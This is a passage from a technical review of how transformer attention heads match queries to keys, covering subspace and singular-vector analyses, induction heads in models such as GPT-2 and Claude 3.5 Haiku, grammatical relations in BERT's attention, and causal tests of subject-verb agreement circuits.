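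They first tried the method on small models where they knew the answer. Each item in a list had two hidden properties and a label. A final vector contained the properties of one item, and the head had to find that item. The residual stream had 32 entries and the head dimension was 8 or 16. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as their total was no more than the head dimension. When the total was larger, the head had to represent the properties in overlapping directions (superposition), and the estimates were wrong. This is a serious limitation, because heads in large language models may well match more features than they have dimensions.

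#### Categories

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the members of a category from a list. Their 2,000 prompts listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles, then named one category. The researchers selected the three heads that attended most strongly to the items in that category. For each category, the matching keys came from its members and the non-matching keys from the other items.

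For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each difference matrix had rank 1, so the five categories together took up five dimensions. Within this subspace, queries for a category aligned with the keys of its members. But the rank of 1 is partly a result of the comparison, because the calculation for fruits, for example, uses only queries for fruits. If those queries were identical, $\Delta C$ would be the product of one query and one difference between average keys, and its rank could not exceed 1 however complicated the keys were.

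An intervention provides better evidence that the head uses these dimensions. The researchers took a key from the requested category and one from another category, and swapped their components in the five-dimensional subspace. In 1,000 test prompts, this moved attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal. Swapping components in five random dimensions had much less effect. Some attention remained on the original item, so the heads must also use features outside the subspace.

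#### Which box is the jam in?

Another set of prompts placed nine things in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. A model can answer by order, if it has recorded that the jam came second and looks for the second box. It can also use the word itself, if the token for the box contains the information that the box holds jam. Earlier research had found evidence that models do both.

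To isolate order, Lee and colleagues always asked about the same thing but changed its place in the list. Matching keys came from the box with the same place as that thing, and non-matching keys came from the other boxes. To isolate word identity, they copied each prompt and changed only the thing it asked about. They then compared keys from the box the original question asked about with keys from the box the altered question asked about.

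In the nine Llama heads that found the right box at least 30 percent of the time, order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and word identity 9 or 10. These dimension counts levelled off once the prompts included enough different things, so the heads did not need a new dimension for every word. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result for order: GPT-2 uses a three-dimensional subspace to track positions in a list. The model had trouble copying the right item when this small subspace had to represent many items.

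Swapping either the order components or the word components of two boxes' keys moved part of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues also ran the category and box interventions on Qwen3-4B.

The method can also divide up a single score. Lee and colleagues split each query into a part in the order subspace, a part in the word subspace and a remainder, and took the dot product of each part with the key. In one example, word identity contributed more to the score than order did, although the word subspace also had more dimensions, and part of the score remained unexplained. If the two subspaces overlap, the method assigns the overlap to whichever one the researchers remove first.

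The number of dimensions is somewhat uncertain because it can depend on the arbitrary matrix $A$ from the section on queries and keys. Changing $A$ turns $\Delta C$ into $A\, \Delta C\, A^{-1}$, which has the same exact rank but can have different singular values. The number of terms needed to reach 99 percent can therefore change, even in Llama and Qwen, where rotary encoding allows fewer choices of $A$.

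The main limitation is that researchers must choose a property and assemble matching and non-matching examples before they can find its subspace. They therefore can't use the method to discover properties they haven't already thought of.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

Applying singular value decomposition to the QK matrix itself requires neither an autoencoder nor a list of properties. The score becomes

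$$
x^T M y = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot x)(v_r \cdot y)
$$

with at most as many terms as the head dimension. The expansion over the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ had the same form, but those rows change with $A$, whereas the singular vectors $u_r$ and $v_r$ depend only on the product $M$.

In a simple head, the singular vectors can coincide with features. Suppose $M$ has a 4 in the verb row and noun column, a 3 in the canine row and feline column, and zeros elsewhere. Its nonzero singular values are 4, with verb and noun as the singular vectors, and 3, with canine and feline. If both entries were 4, the decomposition would no longer be unique. It could also pair an equal mixture of verb and canine with an equal mixture of noun and feline, so the singular vectors would not have to correspond to separate features.

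A trained head might not contain such directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined when it would. They trained a small model to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, along with a head that had to respond when one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along the two features. Training pushes the head to give this pair a high score and all other pairs a low one, and a single term in those two directions does that well. They prove that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

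With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to recognise, the singular vectors still matched the features. The researchers gave every pair a different target strength, which avoids the problem of equal singular values. The features also moved during training, and the ones the head used became nearly perpendicular to the rest. When the head had to recognise more features than it had dimensions, some features shared directions, but most singular vectors still lined up with a feature.

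### Naming the indirect object

Researchers have tested singular-vector methods mostly on one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives the drink), rather than "John", the subject. The model has to find both names and prefer the one that has appeared only once.

Earlier work had identified heads in GPT-2 small that contribute to this. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. At the last token, subject-inhibition heads write information that reduces attention to "John". Name-mover heads then attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

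#### How many directions a score needs

Each head in GPT-2 small has a head dimension of 64, so its score has 64 singular-vector terms. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token. They set aside a group of terms that added up to zero or less, then counted the remaining terms, which were the largest. There were typically 20 or fewer, and often 2 or 3. The number varied with the head's role: a previous-token head used mainly one direction, a subject-inhibition head about six, and a duplicate-token head many. The duplicate-token result makes sense, because checking whether two tokens are identical requires comparing everything that might differ.

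Low counts are weak evidence by themselves, because random terms can also produce them. If the 64 terms were independent random numbers with an average of zero, their sum would typically be about eight times the size of one term, and the largest four or five terms would be enough to reach that. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella ran a better test on Pythia-160M, another small language model. During training, the scores of heads involved in the task became concentrated in fewer directions, and by the end 1 to 4 directions were usually enough. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors, leaving the singular values unchanged, the growing concentration disappeared. Some of the largest contributions came from directions with the smallest singular values, so a researcher who kept only the strongest directions of the QK matrix could miss what the head was matching.

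The directions also affect the model's answers. When Franco and Crovella removed the relevant components from the outputs of individual earlier heads, the residual stream changed very little, but the model's preference for the indirect object over the subject fell in almost every case they tested. Doubling the components increased that preference.

#### Taking the softmax into account

To account for competition between tokens, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, decomposed the difference between a token's score and the average score of the other tokens. With $n$ visible tokens, this relative attention is

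$$
\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \ne j} s_{im}
$$

Relative attention is still linear in the scores, so one can split it into singular-vector terms. Anything that raises all scores equally cancels out. Relative attention is positive for any token that gets more than an even share of the attention, but it can also be positive for a token that gets less. With scores of 3, 1.2, 0 and 0, the second token has a relative attention of $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$ but gets only 13 percent of the weight, about half of an even share.

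Franco and Crovella used this quantity to look for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components writing to it that accounted for a head's attention to a token. The subspaces were again small. Some of the directions they found caused attention sinks, so a direction can affect a score without describing the words.

#### Several functions in one head

Another way to find the important directions is to learn which ones a model doesn't need. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave each singular direction of GPT-2 small's QK matrices, OV matrices and feedforward layers a multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained the multipliers to preserve the model's predictions while turning off as many directions as possible.

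On the indirect-object task, keeping about 9 percent of the directions gave 70 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for the full model. The reduced model gave the same answer as the full one 77 percent of the time, and the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities was 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues also report that they could remove more than 95 percent of directions on two other tasks with little loss. That description is reasonable for choosing a gendered pronoun, where accuracy fell only from 77 to 75 percent, but not for a task that requires a number greater than one in the prompt, where the reduced model matched the full model's answer only 33 percent of the time.

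They describe three directions with different functions in head 9.6, a name mover. One separates names from actions, with an average value of 3.5 for names such as "Mary" and −4.4 for words such as "gave". Another responds to names wherever they occur, often more strongly at the first mention. The third has a value 20 to 25 times larger for the first token of the text than for any other. A single head can thus combine information about a word's kind and its position.

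These descriptions are less certain than the experiments on the whole set of directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each singular direction corresponds to a separate function, and that their method does not fully establish what each direction causes. The multipliers also cannot rotate a direction, so a function that lies between two singular vectors would appear as two functions.

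#### One head, different matches

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced relative attention with the actual attention weight. They split the input to a head into small signals, each the output of one earlier component along one singular direction. They estimated how much each signal contributed to the weight after the softmax, then removed the signals in order of importance until the weight fell below a threshold. For the indirect-object task, using the real softmax reduced the average number of connections in the resulting diagram from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

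A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from texts in which it was strong, and a second step tested whether the description could distinguish such texts from random ones. Descriptions passed for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. A description only had to do better than chance to pass, and signals whose descriptions failed still affected attention. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method does not trace what caused a feedforward layer to produce a signal.

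In the indirect-object task, the name-mover head 9.9 uses different signals depending on whether the answer is the first or second name, a difference that a list of heads would not show. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four earlier heads add a signal to "Kelly", automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because of this signal. In the sentence about Mary and John, the answer is the first name, so the same signal would direct attention to the wrong person. Head 9.9 instead relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure for such prompts. The combined signals on its query side point in partly opposite directions for the two name orders.

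Pythia-160M does not show the same division. Its signals vary more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, many of the same heads take part whether the prompt is in English, Spanish, French or Portuguese, but some of the signals they match are specific to one language.

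## Queries and keys written by earlier layers

From the second layer on, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply vectors that earlier layers have changed, so a word's key can contain information about the words around it as well as the word itself. In the indirect-object task, for example, the attention of name-mover heads such as 9.9 depends on signals that earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. A word's embedding alone cannot supply these signals, because it is the same in every sentence.

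The same thing can happen in the invented model. After its head has run on "dogs chase cats", the vector for "chase" has 0.98 in the entry for "canine subject". A later head whose key projection reads that entry can attend to verbs with a canine subject, even though a verb's embedding doesn't include its subject.

### Three kinds of composition

Suppose an earlier head adds a vector $h_i$ to the residual stream at each position $i$, so that a later head reads $x_i + h_i$. If $M$ is the later head's QK matrix, its score before scaling is

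$$
(x_i + h_i)^T M (x_j + h_j) = x_i^T M x_j + h_i^T M x_j + x_i^T M h_j + h_i^T M h_j
$$

In what Elhage and colleagues call query composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, as in $h_i^T M x_j$. In key composition, it enters the key, as in $x_i^T M h_j$. The term $h_i^T M h_j$ involves both. In value composition, the earlier output enters the later head's value, which affects what the later head passes on but not where it attends.

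Two of these appear in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. *Talking Heads* describes query composition between the subject-inhibition heads and the name movers, which compute their queries from what the inhibition heads wrote at the last token. It also describes value composition between head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, and head 7.9, a subject-inhibition head that passes on what head 3.0 wrote.

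Value composition makes two heads behave like one. If the earlier head has attention weights $a_{jm}$ and OV matrix $O_1$, and the later head has weights $b_{ij}$ and OV matrix $O_2$, their combined contribution at position $i$ is

$$
\sum_j b_{ij}\, O_2 \sum_m a_{jm}\, O_1 x_m = \sum_m \Big(\sum_j b_{ij} a_{jm}\Big)\, O_2 O_1\, x_m
$$

This has the form of a single head's output, with its own attention weights and OV matrix, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that moves information from two tokens back. Two layers of 12 heads each give 144 virtual heads, one for each pairing of a head in the first layer with a head in the second. In the two-layer model they studied, removing the contributions of all virtual heads barely changed the loss, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger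 models.

Query and key composition cannot be reduced to a virtual head, because they change the attention weights. They let a head match words by their context, which a first-layer head cannot do because it only compares two embeddings.

### How an induction head works

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To copy the name, a head at the second "Aunt" has to attend to "Sally" based on the word before it, "Aunt". A first-layer head can't do this, because its score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions. It could learn from training text that "Sally" is a plausible word after "Aunt", but that would not help with a name or made-up word the model had never seen after "Aunt".

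Two heads in different layers can predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt". In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. At "Sally", it records that the previous token was "Aunt". In the later layer, an induction head's key projection reads this record at "Sally", while its query projection reads "Aunt" at the second "Aunt". The key and query match, so the head attends to "Sally", and its OV matrix raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token.

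Numbers make the division of labour clearer. Shorten the text to "Aunt Sally Aunt" and give each vector four entries, for "is Aunt", "is Sally", "after Aunt" and "after Sally". Once the previous-token head has run, the vectors are

$$
\text{Aunt} = (1,0,0,0), \qquad \text{Sally} = (0,1,1,0), \qquad \text{Aunt} = (1,0,0,1)
$$

Let the induction head have

$$
W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
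W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The query at the second "Aunt" is $(5,0)$. The key at "Sally" is $(1,0)$, which gives a score of 5 before scaling, and the other two scores are 0. After division by $\sqrt{2}$, the softmax gives "Sally" 94 percent of the weight. Its value, $(0,1)$, stands for "Sally". The key comes from the same vector as the value, but it identifies the word before "Sally".

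In general, if $P$ is the OV matrix of a previous-token head that gives all its attention to the previous token, the induction head's score contains the term

$$
x_i^T M P\, x_{j-1}
$$

The head therefore compares the current token with the token before each position. If $MP$ gives identical tokens a high score, the head can detect a match for any word.

### The evidence from small models

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021 in two-layer models without feedforward layers. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads used its output to compute their keys. The researchers tested these heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of English could not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the current token had not appeared before,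 they attended to the start marker.

The weights were consistent with this explanation. For each induction head, the OV table and the matrix that compares the current token with the previous one both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the head matches a token with itself and then copies. Elhage and colleagues later found a software error in their measurement of composition. The corrected measurement showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the pair of heads described above is only the simplest design.

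*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, these models learned to make better use of earlier text, and the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little of this ability.

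To test whether the two were connected, Olsson and colleagues changed the keys. In each head, they replaced the key at position $j$ with a mixture of two neighbouring keys,

$$
\sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)\, k_{j-1}
$$

where the model learns $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1. This gives a head information about the previous token without an earlier layer. One-layer models with mixed keys did learn to make better use of earlier text, and deeper models learned it sooner. Disabling the induction heads in small models without feedforward layers removed almost all of the ability. For their largest models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, so their broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most learning from context at any size, rests on weaker evidence.

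Researchers have also seen signs of a different design in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its embeddings. In this design, an earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position vector. The induction head's query projection then converts this into the next position, where "Sally" is. This is query composition. The key at "Sally" only has to encode its own position, not the word before it.

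### Tracing queries and keys to their sources

Models with rotary encoding don't add position vectors to the stream, so they need another way to shift information by one token. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traced the whole route in a rotary model with 127 million parameters. On repeated random tokens, one induction head gave the correct token 70 percent of its attention on average. About 53 percent of the induction head's key came through one previous-token head and 35 percent through another. When the researchers set the output of both previous-token heads to zero, the induction head's attention to the correct token fell to 1 percent.

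The first feedforward layer also contributes, by adding a constant vector at every position. This vector gives the previous-token heads in this model the queries and keys they need, which barely vary from word to word. Setting the layer's output to zero cut the main previous-token head's attention to the previous token from 99 to 3 percent, but replacing the output with its average left the head intact. In the induction heads, at least 84 percent of the squared size of the queries and keys is in the slowly rotating pairs, which suits matching words at any distance.

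Fittschen and colleagues then wrote an equivalent set of weights by hand into a randomly initialised model. Before any training, the model's four induction heads gave 74 to 81 percent of their attention to the correct token. After training on 30 million words, the model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for one that started with ordinary random weights. This is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, at least for exact repeats of a short sequence.

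Attention heads in other models have less distinct roles. In the four-layer model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines, the main previous-token head gives the previous token only about 60 percent of its attention, and several other heads in the layer do part of the same job. Removing a single component of $W_Q$ that spans these heads sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of them.

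Evidence from larger models is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that disabling eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B cut accuracy on repeated random text from 4 percent to zero, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. But in the OLMoE model, disabling random heads also did most of the damage, cutting accuracy from 4.8 to 1.3 percent. These models rarely solved the task even with all heads active, so the test cannot show much.

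A model that fills in masked tokens needs both query and key composition. The mask token has the same embedding everywhere, so an induction head has nothing specific to match at the position to be filled. In the small models of this kind described in *Induction in Both Directions*, first-layer heads write the previous and next tokens into the stream at every position, and the induction heads then compare the neighbours of the mask with the neighbours of earlier and later words.

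To separate the effects of the two neighbours, the researchers gave the models two passages that supported different answers. One matched the mask's left neighbour and the other matched its right neighbour. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Disabling the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer in the right-neighbour passage, and disabling the next-token head shifted it the other way.

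### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution, which splits attention scores into feature pairs, to find out how a large commercial model completes the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The model follows the two-step outline but matches on more than a word's identity.

In the first step, heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and turn an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature. Their attention scores depend mostly on a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding a name" feature in the key, which also responds to words such as "Mr.". So these heads act like previous-token heads here, but their attention depends on the kinds of words they connect. Kamath and colleagues did not settle what role position plays. If a text contains several titles, something must make "Sally" attend to the nearest one.

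In the second step, heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" both because they tend to attend to names and because they match a more specific feature, "name of aunt or uncle". The embedding of "Sally" cannot supply this feature reliably, since many people called Sally are not aunts, so earlier layers have to add it from the context.

The researchers tested the specific match by scaling down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the keys of the relevant heads, while leaving them in the values. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so the copying depended on these features in the keys. The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the attention weights of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

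With a longer name, a query and key can match in several ways at once. After "Aunt Mary Sue", a later "Aunt Mary" leads the model to predict "Sue". One part of the score pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, as in the simple induction head. Another pairs "name of aunt or uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. Pairing "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle" contributes little, so the two matches are largely independent and the head needs at least two dimensions for them. Names also receive some attention whatever the query contains.

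Head 5.5 in GPT-2 is a smaller example of matching by category. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that this head attends from the second "John" in a sentence to "went", the word after the first "John". A "names" component in the query and a "token followed a name" component in the key contribute most to this attention, and editing them removed the pattern. These components cannot distinguish "John" from "Mary", so the head would also need a more specific match in a sentence with several names.

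### Matching by rhyme and other loose induction

Olsson and colleagues had already noticed that some induction heads do more than repeat text exactly. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test with random tokens also attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. In a list of labelled word pairs, another head attended from "January bird" mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, it put about 65 percent of its attention on lines with the right pattern. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads match abstract features, but could not trace the mechanism.

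*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so the head cannot be matching an earlier copy of it. The leading query feature represents the "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the leading key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The line break's own embedding carries no information about sound, so an earlier layer must have written information about the rhyme there. The OV matrix then copies as in ordinary induction, turning "current token is a line break" into "say a line break".

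Other heads in the model match words with their translations or opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle". Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers mostly copy exact repeats, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The usual score for finding induction heads counts only exact repeats, so it can miss the heads that match loosely. The feature-level explanation of the rhyme is based on a single pair of positions. It has less support than the explanation of the "Aunt Sally" case, where an intervention changed the model's answer.

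Heads that match words loosely do not always copy them literally. When a model translates, a later step has to produce the word in the other language. Olsson and colleagues tested a translation head on repeated random text, where it scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying. A literal copying head scored 0.75 for attention and 0.89 for copying. They guessed that later layers process the translation head's output further. The concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found also pass on a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training, so literal copying may be a starting point for looser kinds. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

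The softmax allows partial matches even without abstract features. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can give some weight to contexts that only partly match, much as older language models based on word counts combined evidence from longer and shorter sequences. The proof constructs suitable parameters, so it shows that the architecture allows this but not that trained models learn it.

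### What an attention map leaves out

Researchers often display a head's attention weights as lines between words. For the simple induction head, a strong line runs from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". The head computes the score for "Sally" by comparing the second "Aunt" with the first, though no line connects those two words. The score would be the same if the text said "Aunt lamp", so it doesn't depend on the relation between a title and a name that the line seems to show.

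Elhage and colleagues use induction heads as a warning about attention maps. An induction head's map correctly shows where the copied word came from, but not why the head attended there or what the previous-token head is for. A table of QK scores between plain embeddings doesn't show these things either, because it omits everything that earlier layers add.

Gradient-based methods, which measure how much a small change to each word would affect the output, can also miss the first "Aunt". When the induction head gives nearly all its weight to "Sally", a small change to the key hardly changes that weight, so "Aunt" appears unimportant even though it determined the key.

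In deeper models, the attended word can look unrelated. In *HeadVis*, for example, a head attends to the word "a" because an earlier head wrote information about Zambia there. Changing the text can help show whether a head is matching the attended word itself or information from elsewhere. If the head still attends to the same position when "lamp" replaces "Sally", but stops when "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt", it is matching the preceding word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both changes would probably affect attention, because the heads also respond to "Sally" as a name.

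## Which relations heads match, and whether one head holds one relation

In 2019, two research groups used attention maps to look for grammatical relations in BERT. BERT has no causal mask, so a word can attend to words on either side of it. The results show which relations the attention follows, but not whether the model uses them.

### Grammar in BERT's attention maps

Dependency grammar describes a sentence by linking each word to one other word, its governor. In "the dog chased a cat", "cat" depends on "chased" as its object, and "a" depends on "cat" as its determiner. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of the 144 heads in BERT-base as a simple parser. For every word in a set of annotated newspaper articles, the head's guess was the other word that received the most attention. They counted how often the guesses agreed with the annotation,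 testing attention from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent.

Position alone is often enough to find the related word, since a determiner, for example, usually comes just before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left". In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on larger models with 384 heads each. They also tested a BERT with random weights, to see how well the best of several hundred heads can do by chance.

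The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The BERT-base results are from Clark and colleagues and the BERT-large results from Htut and colleagues, who used different texts and ignored the direction of a link.

| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed distance | BERT-large, best head | Fixed distance | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of a verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
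| Determiner of a noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject of a verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

For objects and determiners, the best heads do far better than any rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, although BERT's training included no grammatical labels. The results for subjects are weaker. For adjectives and adverbs, a fixed-distance rule does nearly as well, so a head could get most of its score by attending to a neighbouring word. Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a rule that matches identical nouns and 69 percent for a more elaborate set of rules.

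No head parses whole sentences well. The best one in BERT-base found 34.5 percent of all governors, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues built the best complete tree they could from each head's attention weights. These trees were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though they gave the method the correct root word.

The grammatical relations also don't correspond one-to-one to heads. In the results Clark and colleagues list, one head in the fourth layer was the best at four relations. It linked adjectives to nouns, nouns to the nouns they modify, and two kinds of auxiliary verb to the main verb. In three of these relations, the second word immediately follows the first about 70 percent of the time, but for auxiliaries of passive verbs the figure is only about 40 percent. This head may follow one broad pattern,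 linking a word to the one it introduces, which grammarians divide into four relations.

Combining heads recovers much more grammar. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to weight the attention of all the heads according to the two words involved, and it found 77 percent of governors. The same classifier did much worse on a BERT whose layers had random weights, so the result depended on BERT's training as well as the classifier's.

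### The dispute over attention as explanation

A head could attend reliably from objects to verbs without affecting BERT's predictions. In 2019, researchers disagreed about how far attention weights explain a model's output, although they mostly tested an older kind of network than the transformer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then take a single attention-weighted average of the resulting vectors. One of these networks classified a film review as negative and attended strongly to "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave practically the same output. Shuffling the original weights typically changed the output for this review by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

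They also compared attention with how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. For film reviews, the rank correlation averaged about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging. The first correlation may be lower because, in a network that reads word by word, the vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste", so attending to either word may have the same effect. The same can happen in transformers from the second layer on.

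Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced attention with a plain average. On two collections of news texts, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01. Attention could not explain much on these texts, because the networks performed almost as well without it. They then trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. This succeeded to varying degrees, so they accept that very different weights can lead to the same predictions.

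However, the alternative weights were usually less useful in another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set to weight the words in a simpler network, which processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700. On medical records about anaemia, the original and alternative weights did equally well. In most of the tests, then, trained attention identified informative words.

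Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Larger weights tended to have larger effects, but in many cases gradients predicted the effects better.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a more recent example from a model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where it was most likely to use the word anyway, the model gave the mention of that word in the instruction 1.1 percent of its attention when it failed and 1.2 percent when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent either way. These averages over all heads and layers could hide a large difference in a few heads, but they show that a summary of attention can miss whatever determines the outcome.

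Intervening on a head avoids much of this dispute. If changing its output changes the prediction, the head matters for that prediction, whatever its attention weights look like.

### Causal tests of subject–verb agreement

Subject-verb agreement is a good test because the correct verb form depends on the subject even when another noun comes between them. A model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of single heads on this choice in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M.

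Let $G$ be the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Let $G_{\text{other}}$ be the same difference after "The keys to the cabinet", where it should be negative. Yao and colleagues recomputed $G$ with the head's output replaced by its average ($G_{\text{avg}}$) and with the output copied from the plural sentence ($G_{\text{swap}}$). They then calculated

$$
\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad
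\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}
$$

using averages over many pairs of sentences. Suppose $G = 3$ and $G_{\text{other}} = -3$. If averaging the head's output lowers $G$ to 0.6, the head's necessity is 0.8. If copying its output from the plural sentence changes $G$ to $-1.5$, its sufficiency is 0.75, so this one head does three-quarters of what changing "key" to "keys" would do.

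Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement early, choosing the right verb for both sentences in 99 percent of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Two heads then carried the subject's number to the position before the verb. By the end of training, a different head did this, and accuracy was still 95 percent. Many of the same neurons (single units of the feedforward layers) still responded to the subject's number, but the new head now carried their information to the verb. The heads responsible often changed in the smaller models too.

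In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and one head account for most of the effect. The same set also works for sentences with relative clauses and for ordinary text from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues found that information about the subject's number (singular or plural) passes through a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional space. To find which head carried a neuron's information, they held fixed the value that the head reads at the earlier word. The subject's number therefore reaches the verb through the value and output projections, while the query-key match determines where the head reads it.

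Agreement also depends on much more than attention. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (2026) studies syntactic transformations of sentences by setting the output of each head and each feedforward layer to zero in turn. Feedforward layers accounted for 65 percent of the total effect and heads for 35 percent. Adding up these separate effects gives only a rough guide, because heads and feedforward layers depend on each other's output.

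#### The same heads in different languages

The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes an earlier finding that Gemma 2B uses the same circuit for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

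In each prompt, Gidi and colleagues named a verb, asked for its present tense and gave a pronoun. They ran each prompt with two different pronouns, such as "I" and "she", and copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. This gave them a map for each language of how each head affected the verb ending. Within each model, they correlated the maps for different languages.

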